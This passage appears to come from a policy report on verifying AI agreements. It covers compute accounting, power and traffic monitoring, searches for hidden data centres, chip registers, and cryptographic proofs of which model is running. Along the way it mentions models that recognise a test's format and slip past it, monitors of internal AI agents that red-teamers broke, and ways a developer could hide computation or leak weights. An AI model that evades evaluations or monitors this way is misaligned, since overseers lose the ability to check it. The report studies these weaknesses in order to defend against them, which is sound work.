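Repeating tests helps if each one has an independent chance of finding the problem. Five independent tests that each detect a dangerous ability half the time will detect it 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If all five miss it for the same reason, perhaps because the model recognises their common format, the chance stays at 50%. Auditors therefore gain more from using different methods and teams than from repeating the same questions. Repetition is more clearly useful for catching configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's certificate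 lapse automatically when a developer makes a material change, though experts have not yet agreed how large a change would count.

Continuous monitoring is less artificial than testing because it records what models do in real use. It could also shorten delays like the 72 days that Anthropic took to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. But METR's *Updates* list two exercises in 2026 in which researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities both times. An AAL-3 auditor has to assume that monitoring works as intended, and these findings make that assumption risky for now.

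### Who pays, and who audits the auditors

In most industries, the audited company pays its auditors, who may lose clients they disappoint. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on the audit's result, but they recognise that an auditor may still want to please the client to win the next contract. They urge experiments with other ways of paying auditors. In the meantime, they recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they examine and that audit firms not sell consulting services to those companies.

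Another common safeguard, limiting an auditor's dependence on any one client, is hard to apply to frontier AI. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If a specialist firm audited only the six companies that set dates under the White House Accord and charged them equally, each would provide about 17% of its fees. The firm would need other kinds of customers, or regulators would have to accept a higher limit.

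METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also needs for its own research. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at the estimated minimum of $1 million each, so donors could fund many audits. However, a donor-funded evaluator still depends on the company for access and might hesitate to publish something that would end that access. METR's criticism of Anthropic in November suggests that this pressure has not stopped it from criticizing developers.

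Auditors can also become a security risk, because they hold secrets from several companies. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. A state that wanted a developer's secrets might well find it easier to break into a small nonprofit auditor than into the developer.

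Financial auditors faced a similar loss of trust after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues suggest an equivalent for AI that would certify auditors, read their unredacted reports and repeat parts of their work. California's registry is a modest start, since applicants mainly have to describe their services, qualifications and procedures.

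Such a board would have let someone other than METR and Anthropic check the redacted evidence on research acceleration. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to obtain the full report and to subpoena the company if necessary.

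## Finding computation that was not declared

METR could assess only the models and records that Anthropic showed it. To find work that a developer left out of every record, a verifier can look for the chips that ran it, since chips are much harder to hide than software. Baker and colleagues set out four subgoals, the last two of which cover this search, starting with known data centres and then moving to hidden ones.

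### Accounting for every chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and cloud companies already use it to bill their customers. Compute accounting compares the chip-hours that a data centre had available with those that its declared work needed, much as the IAEA balances the books of a plutonium plant:

unexplained chip-hours = available − needed for declared work − idle

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100 chips and the verifier examines 30 days of work.

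| | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available: 100,000 chips × 720 hours | 72 |
| Declared training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, at 40% utilisation | 25 |
| Declared service to customers | 30 |
| Idle or under repair, according to power meters | 7 |
| Unexplained | 10 |

At the same 40% utilisation, 10 million chip-hours are enough for 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations. That many chip-hours every month would reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in seven months.

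The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can be anything from below 1% to about 90%. If the developer reached 50% in its declared training run, the run took only 20 million chip-hours and the real gap is 15 million. If it reached only 30%, the run took 33 million and most of the apparent gap is ordinary inefficiency. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume a high but achievable utilisation, so that a skilful developer can't hide chip-hours by running more efficiently than assumed. Honest developers with less efficient software will then look suspicious, and the verifier may have to help them improve it.

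The verifier also has to check that the declared work took place, because a developer could invent jobs to hide undeclared computation. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. A verifier can pick one at random, repeat the declared steps with the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next copy. For a chatbot service, the verifier can rerun a random sample of customers' prompts. The developer will want these checks to keep its data confidential. Rounding differences between chips can change the results slightly, which complicates the comparison. Researchers have done only limited experiments on whether a developer could fabricate a training record that passes.

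### Measuring power and network traffic

If the verifier doesn't trust the operator's own logs, it can attach instruments to the machines. An electricity meter shows when chips are busy, and in principle the energy they use indicates how many operations they performed:

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The second term is hard to determine because it varies with the type of calculation, the speed of the chip, the cooling and, slightly, the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput changed by 1–2% with the time of day. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole building's energy use, but the verifier must then subtract the energy used for cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately is more precise but could require millions of sensors worldwide.

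Inspectors could also use network taps, which copy data as it passes between machines. Chips training the same model exchange data constantly, and this traffic should fit the declared job. Inside a server, chips communicate at around a terabyte a second over proprietary connections, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to fit a tap there. Traffic between servers is slower and easier to reach, but reveals less. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, it would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only a random sample. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that proving from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program was still an unsolved problem.

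The evidence on power measurement has improved since then. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its supply current. A detection program learned to recognize declared work from recordings of the chip generating text, reading prompts and standing idle, without needing examples of forbidden work. Every second, the program examined a new five-second stretch of current, and it raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches looked unfamiliar.

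On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of up to four minutes among the declared work. The program detected all 188 episodes that counted towards the result, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate sounds low, but a large data centre has many chips. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce

10,000 × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 hours per alarm ≈ 27,000 false alarms a day.

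If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, the verifier would need more than 560 inspectors working eight-hour shifts. The true alarm rate could be much higher or lower, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. It served a model for less than half an hour with no alarms, but so short a test can't rule out a rate of six an hour. At that rate, 10,000 busy chips would produce about 1.5 million alarms a day.

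A verifier could cope with many false alarms by looking for groups of alarms. At Kimpson's rate, about 19 of the 10,000 chips would raise a false alarm in any minute, while a hidden training job on 1,000 chips would set off about 1,000 alarms within seconds. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms, provided that false alarms on different chips are independent, which they might not be if, for example, the operator updated the software on every chip at once.

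An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, the program reacted almost continuously to ordinary non-AI computing. Kimpson therefore treats an alarm as a reason to ask questions, like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards.

The check fails if its baseline recordings are incomplete or corrupted. Some failures are obvious because the alarm sounds almost constantly. In others, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that no training is hidden. Kimpson advises verifiers to supervise the baseline recordings, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with training they know about. A monitor using a baseline from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

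Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, while frontier training uses many thousands of chips. Larger jobs may be easier to detect because chips working together exchange data in recognisable patterns, which Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, found made training spread over several chips harder to hide. Their program was 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but its detection rate fell to 43% against one form of concealment that was not in the examples it had learned from. It also used readings from the chips, which a suspicious government might not trust.

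In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated an upper limit on how much computation a given power record could conceal. This limit falls sharply once the verifier can rerun the declared work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same researchers used a program to detect training hidden within work declared as serving customers, based on the power use of an entire data centre. The power data were simulated, so the method still has to be shown to work at a real site.

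### A gateway that fingerprints traffic

A developer who trains a secret model usually wants to get the model, or its answers, out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway through which all traffic must pass. The gateway calculates a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data and that nobody can turn back into the original. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data.

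Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. For each one, the developer must produce the matching data and have the computation repeated in a secure facility. If the result has the same hash, the original work was as declared. If enough samples match, the verifier can conclude that the chips had little time left for anything else. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If the developer has misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a

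1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

chance of finding at least one false record.

Two rival governments might each suspect the other of tampering with such a device. Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, to give each side its own copy of the signals. Each side can then check what the other's equipment did, without needing a processor that both trust. The gateway also standardises the timing and technical labels of data packets, which leaves less room for hidden messages.

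No working version of this gateway exists. Cankaya and colleagues designed it and simulated it in Python, where it handled about 39 million bits a second. By their own deliberately pessimistic estimate, a data centre with 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that closing the gap is an engineering problem, because stock exchanges already use fast network taps and other groups have built equipment that cleans traffic at high speed. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Storage also looks affordable, since a year's data would fill about 1,260 petabytes, or €22.5 million worth of disks at early 2026 prices, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

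The remaining weaknesses are more serious than the cost. The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, so inspectors would have to watch for other connections. AI models' answers also vary slightly for technical reasons, which leaves some room to hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. More exact methods of repeating a model's calculations could largely close this gap. The gateway would still not stop a developer from running a secret model inside the building and acting on a short message from it.

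### Searching for hidden data centres

Instruments in declared buildings can't reveal a building the verifier doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well different search methods work as the hidden site gets smaller. The table combines its findings with the time each site would need to perform 10²⁶ operations, assuming H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

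| Chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it by satellite if nobody hides it | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Good | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for so small a building | Good | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Poor | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor | 79 years |

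The 10 MW boundary is based on one open-source program that classifies satellite images. The program detected every data centre in its sample above that size and none below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state could deliberately hide larger sites from satellites too. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Some researchers worry about underwater data centres, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

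Electricity records are also more useful for finding large sites than small ones. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike an office. Probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to check, though they would also have to exclude cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, which can have the same steady demand. A hidden site using 0.1 MW would be one among millions of medium-sized commercial customers. The verifier needs the utility's cooperation to see any of these records, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

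### Following the chips

Sales records are better evidence of who owns chips than of where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers have produced about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its survey of buildings, which covered only large sites, located only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips without known owners, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary companies. If one state had secretly collected them all, and they were as fast as H100s, it could fill ten clusters of 100,000 chips each.

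New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agreement could give each chip a number at the factory and require its owner to report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the registered chips, as nuclear inspectors do with containers. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

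A chip could also help prove its own location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 km in ten milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time must be within 1,500 km of the server. Several dozen servers could cover the world, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years.

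Neither method finds chips that were already in private hands when the register began, unless their owners declare them. Customs data can reveal suspicious trade through third countries, but some chips have evaded American export controls by that route. The register would also need the cooperation of every country with an advanced chip factory. China is investing heavily in its own factories, so a register that relied on TSMC would gradually cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

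### People who know

A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might report it. The published list of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 has 287 names, and Google's list for its first Gemini models has 1,254. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, electricians, suppliers and accountants. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government would try to involve as few people as possible and choose loyal ones, so the real chance could be lower.

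Baker and colleagues suggest how a whistleblower programme could work in a country that watches its citizens closely. The agreement would require companies to send relevant employees, a few at a time, to an office the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees would read the company's declarations about their own work and could point out anything false. The verifier might offer money or asylum, and reward only reports it could confirm, to discourage false accusations.

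In interviews, inspectors can also check employees' accounts for contradictions. But employees who have rehearsed well may not contradict one another, and an honest employee may not know about a secret project elsewhere in the company. As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people will need to know about such a project, though Baker and colleagues expect that some would still have to manage it and maintain the buildings.

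Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent. They can intercept communications, recruit informants and break into computers. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But other governments can't easily check secret evidence. A small state without a strong intelligence service would have to trust a larger one, which may have reasons to accuse a rival or to stay silent.

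These methods are most useful together. If a state puts its chips underground to hide them from satellites, it needs more construction workers, and any of those workers could become a whistleblower.

### What a verifier could use now

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 hardware methods by readiness. The table draws mainly on that work, but also on Baker and colleagues' judgements about taps and staff, and Koopmanschap and Barten's about satellites.

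| | Known data centres | Hidden data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud billing records; rough power monitoring; inspections; automatic recognition of training where the operator cooperates | Trade data; satellite images of large sites; whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence |
| Needs engineering | Recognition of training where the operator may be cheating | Chip register; location checks by software |
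| Needs research | Counters inside chips; proof of training by rerunning it; attestation for large clusters; analysis of network taps | Location hardware that resists tampering; reliable detection of small sites |

Ansari points out that the methods most useful for a treaty are the least mature. Chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters inside chips, and replacing enough old chips with the new ones would take another four years. A government that ordered the work today would therefore wait five and a half to eight years. Sensors and taps outside the chip could come sooner, because operators can add some of them to existing machines.

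Current methods would probably make it risky to hide a data centre with 100,000 chips, which has a huge power supply, many suppliers and a large staff. They give much less assurance about undeclared work inside a known data centre, where billing records come from the operator and inspectors can't see what a chip is calculating.

### Many small clusters instead of one large one

Most of these methods are designed for frontier training that takes place in a few large buildings. But developers can divide a training run among distant sites that exchange data only occasionally. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one case, the sites synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether distributed training can match the scale of the largest training runs.

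*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a loophole in rules that require owners to report only clusters above a certain size. A developer could train a model across many clusters just below that size and not report it. The paper considers the strictest limit in any published proposal, 16 H100 chips per site, with connections between sites thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre. If dividing the work caused no loss of efficiency, a developer would need about 500 such sites to perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. The same proposal would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and five sites would be enough to reach that total.

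The same problem affects models in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small installations could together do as much work as one large one, even if each was too small to notice. Ansari quotes one critic, the scholar Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require controlling computers in general, which Mueller considers unrealistic.

Defenders of verification reply that a register tracks individual chips, so it works equally well whether a buyer puts 10,000 of them in one building or spreads them across 600. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip enters a monitored site, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. These replies answer much of the objection for specialised AI chips, but they don't cover ordinary gaming processors, which neither Koopmanschap and Barten nor Baker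 and colleagues try to track.

Baker and colleagues also argue that a project spread across many sites needs many accomplices, any of whom could report it. More sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. If each of 500 sites had a 1% chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site were only 0.1%, they would have a 39% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors who found one room with 16 chips would still have to recognise it as part of something larger, perhaps from its network traffic.

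Governments could lower the size at which owners must register a cluster, but they would then have to supervise many universities and small companies. Baker and colleagues prefer to leave smaller projects unverified, but this becomes harder to accept as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed halves every year, as in the earlier example, a job that now needs 10,000 chips for 290 days will need 1,250 chips for the same length of time three years from now. A site of that size uses little more than 1 MW and would look much like a hospital from the air.

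## Checking compliance without revealing secrets

Chip counts and power readings can show that a data centre is busy, but not which model it is running. A developer could show this by opening its model, data and code to inspectors, but no developer will do so for a rival state, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confirm one fact about a secret file without seeing it.

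Suppose an auditor tested a model in March and found it acceptable. In June the developer sells access to a model of the same name, and a foreign government wants to know whether it is the one the auditor tested. The developer may have retrained the model, compressed it to save money, or kept the weights and changed the system around them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a hidden change of this kind at Anthropic to how Claude Fable handled some requests about developing frontier AI. After public criticism the company reversed course, and Fable now openly passes such requests to an older model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, concludes that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods.

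### Committing to a secret file

A hash, the kind of fingerprint that the proposed gateway would calculate for a data centre's traffic, can also identify a model. It is typically 256 bits long however large the file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. This lets the developer commit to a model without showing it:

1. Before the audit, the developer computes the hash of the weights and gives it to the foreign government.
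2. The auditor computes the hash of the file it tests and puts the result in its report.
3. In June, someone computes the hash of the file on the serving machines and compares it with the auditor's.

A dishonest developer would want two files with the same hash, a harmless one to test and a powerful one to serve. With a 256-bit hash function, finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts. A machine that tried 10²⁰ files a second would need about 100 billion years.

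Short files need extra protection. If the developer hashed a one-line system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), the government could hash millions of likely prompts until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it.

To commit to a large file, the developer can build a Merkle tree by splitting the file into, say, a million blocks, hashing each one, and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The developer can later reveal one block and use about 20 other hashes to prove that the block belongs to the committed file.

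A server can hash a terabyte in minutes, and software companies routinely publish hashes of their products. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes that AI developers include a hash in each model's name, because the same name may refer to different models on different days. Step 3 is the difficult one because the developer controls the serving machines and could show an inspector the right file while the machines use another.

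### Repeating a random sample of the work

The verifier can instead check the machines' output by rerunning a random sample of customers' requests, as it would when accounting for chip-hours. Each day, the developer first hands over a single hash covering all requests, answers and the random numbers used to choose words. A machine in a closed room then loads the committed weights, repeats the sampled requests and reports only whether the answers match, so the weights and conversations stay in the room.

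If the developer answered 5% of requests with a different model, 60 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The developer has to provide the hash before it learns which requests will be checked, or it could prepare correct answers for only those requests. The developer might also invent the whole record, so the verifier can buy access as an ordinary customer and look for its own conversations in it.

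Even an honest developer may fail an exact comparison, because computers round their results. If a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers, in an order that can depend on how many requests they are processing at once. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that if rounding changes one word of an answer, every later word changes too.

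In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab put the same question 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, using settings that should always give the same answer, and got 80 different ones. When they fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. Getting identical results from different types of chip is harder. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* reports exact repeats of training across three types of Nvidia chip, but only for models of up to 117 million parameters.

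The verifier can also tolerate small differences. *TOPLOC* describes a method that stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the raw data. In the paper's experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or number format with no false alarms. But the verifier needs the model's weights, which a foreign government will not have.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) avoids this by putting all the intermediate results of a calculation in a Merkle tree and opening a few of them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. Each check also reveals some of the weights, so the method suits a published model better than a secret one.

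### Attestation by the chip

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts its working memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a signing key. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software and signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation.

In the example, the government sends the June server a new random number. The server returns a signed report containing this number and the hashes of the software and the weights. Including the number stops the developer from replaying an old report. The government compares the hashes with those in the auditor's report. It learns what the chip has loaded while the weights stay encrypted.

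A software hash means little to a government that doesn't know what the software does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends software that anyone can rebuild from published source code to get the same hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that already comes close to what the example needs. The service runs a language model in protected memory and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

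Confidential computing slows the chips by less than 5%, but agreeing on what to run takes much longer than running it. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, neither side risked a real secret, because the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's tests. The computation ran for 71 seconds of the 28-minute session, and the participants spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving it.

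In August 2026, Google DeepMind tested its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons and, separately, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this mutual protection as the milestone that the 2024 pilot had not reached. The test used one H100 chip, while the largest models would need a protected cluster.

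Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the Google pilot. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and outsiders could not rebuild every part of the system software. A Google service also signed and verified the attestation report. Google therefore owned the model, the cloud it ran on and the service used to verify the cloud. An auditor with a contract may accept that, as the evaluators did, but a Chinese ministry would have little reason to do so.

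Both sides also have to trust the chipmaker, which could forge attestations if it misused its keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so China would be relying on companies that answer to its rival, and the United States would have the same worry about chips from Huawei. A developer that runs its own data centre could also extract the attestation keys, because it has physical access to the servers. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses such access to extract the keys with equipment costing less than $1,000.

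### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

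To prove something about an AI model, the developer writes the model's whole calculation as a set of equations and encodes the values as polynomials. A wrong step produces a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points. If the verifier picks one of p possible points at random, a false calculation passes with probability at most d/p. For a degree of one million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, this limit is about 5 × 10⁻³². The developer adds random values to hide the weights. It can also derive the "random" points from a hash of its own cryptographic commitments, so that anyone can check the finished proof without taking part in making it.

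The foreign government could then pick any answer it received in June and ask for a proof that the committed weights produced it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposed this use, but the largest models in its demonstration were small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

The largest demonstration is FlashProve, a research prototype Anthropic released on 2 November 2026. It produces proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 can process about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que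 permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. That is too much for a developer to prove every request, but the government could ask for proofs of one request in 1,000, chosen afterwards, which would increase the developer's chip time by about 7% to 9%.

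A more serious problem is that FlashProve proves the output of a copy of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the copy's preferred token at every position. Solberg notes that on one set of texts, the copy and the 16-bit model preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions. If these differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about 0.1% of the time (0.932¹⁰⁰). An honest developer that served the ordinary version would therefore almost always fail a check that required every token to match.

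One answer is to serve the whole-number version. Solberg's Sable is designed for this and has produced proofs for texts of up to 16,384 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. The whole-number version predicts text somewhat less well than the original. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights.

Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lets a provider keep its ordinary software and checks random parts of the calculation, allowing for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every answer and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and several times the resources. Song's full proofs so far cover much smaller models. Proofs about how a developer trained a model are also at an earlier stage, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports measurements for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

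### A data centre that both sides trust

Two governments could also build and guard a small data centre together. Harack and colleagues propose combining it with simple verification devices in ordinary data centres, and think this could work within a few years if states made a serious effort. In the example, the developer would bring its weights and its June records in encrypted form. The joint facility would check that the weights match the auditor's hash, rerun a sample of requests, release a yes or no, and erase everything else.

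Each answer reveals a little information, and the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit their number.

Developers may refuse to send their weights anywhere. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Small, simple devices perform the security-critical functions, so the two sides don't have to trust the same fast chips. Inspectors check the wiring and control access to the building. In principle, engineers could build the system from parts already on sale, but Baker and colleagues list jointly secured clusters among the things that still need to be built.

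| Method | What the verifier learns | What stays hidden | What both sides must trust | Cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Whether a file is the one committed to | The file | The hash function, and whoever hashes the file in use | Minutes per terabyte | Everyday use in software |
| Random re-execution | Whether sampled answers came from the committed model | Weights and conversations, if the room is secure | The machine that repeats the work | A small share of the original computing | Exact repeats with 235 billion parameters, on a published model |
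| Attestation | What software and weights a chip has loaded | Weights and test questions | The chipmaker, the software and the server's physical security | Under 5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That committed weights produced an answer | Weights | The mathematics and the checking software | 72 to 94 times ordinary processing | 400 billion parameters, up to 1,024 tokens |
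| Joint data centre | Answers to agreed questions | Everything else brought inside | The building, its guards and its equipment | No reliable figure | None |

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, they have to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier keeps the measurement inside a closed device that shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed the idea together between 1996 and 2002. In 2009, a Russian weapons laboratory demonstrated a device it had built to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set amount.

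In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a zero-knowledge version, which compares an item with a warhead already known to be genuine. The inspectors fire neutrons through both and count how many reach each detector. Suppose 300 get through a genuine warhead at one spot. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. If the host preloads every detector this way, the inspectors see 1,000 everywhere for a genuine warhead and learn nothing about its design. A fake that lets 350 neutrons through at that spot produces 1,050. The inspectors randomly assign one set of detectors to the known warhead and another to the item being checked, to stop the host from preloading a set to suit a fake. Researchers at Princeton demonstrated the method in 2016, using metal cubes in place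 of warheads.

The host must know that such a device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must know that the green light doesn't come on for everything. Whoever is last alone with the device could alter it, and the host will not let the inspectors take home a machine that has measured a warhead. Britain and Norway began working on this in 2007 and jointly designed a device from simple parts. If there are several identical copies, inspectors can choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

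Glaser and Moritz Kütt later built an information barrier using a processor from 1975, because nobody at that time could have planted a back door for warhead inspections. That processor has about 3,500 transistors, few enough to examine under a microscope. An H100 has 80 billion, according to Ansari. Baker and colleagues describe checking a scanned chip against its published design as an open problem. A joint data centre would therefore need far more complicated equipment than a warhead detector, and no treaty has yet relied on an information barrier even to confirm a warhead.

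### What a valid proof can miss

A proof covers only what the developer included in it. Even if the foreign government receives proof that the tested weights produced an answer, the developer may have added a hidden instruction to the prompt or switched off a safety filter. Solberg observes that FlashProve would also accept an answer that the developer had cut short. The commitment therefore has to cover the prompts, filters and routing rules as well as the weights.

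The developer could also serve the tested model to accounts it suspects of belonging to a government, and another model to everyone else. To detect this, the verifier would have to sample ordinary customers' conversations. Sampling the public service would still miss any model that the developer uses only internally. And if the March audit missed a dangerous ability, even a perfect proof in June that the model hasn't changed would not reveal it.

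The hash also can't show whether an honestly updated model needs a new audit, because correcting a minor fault in the weights produces a completely different hash, just as extensive retraining would.

### New attacks on cryptography

All of these methods depend on cryptography, and AI systems found new cryptographic weaknesses in late 2026. In November, Google DeepMind announced two in 1024-bit RSA, an old system for encryption and digital signatures. The RSA findings do not concern hash functions such as BLAKE2b and BLAKE3, which FlashProve and Sable rely on. Attestation does use digital signatures, so a verifier should check each chip's signature system and key length.

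Anthropic and OpenAI have found other weaknesses that they have not published. They say these pose no immediate threat to the public, and said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of them affect the methods described here. Negotiators could reduce the risk by requiring two commitments to each model, made with unrelated hash functions. A cheating developer would then have to find two files whose hashes match under both functions.

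## When one state can rely on another's audits and reports

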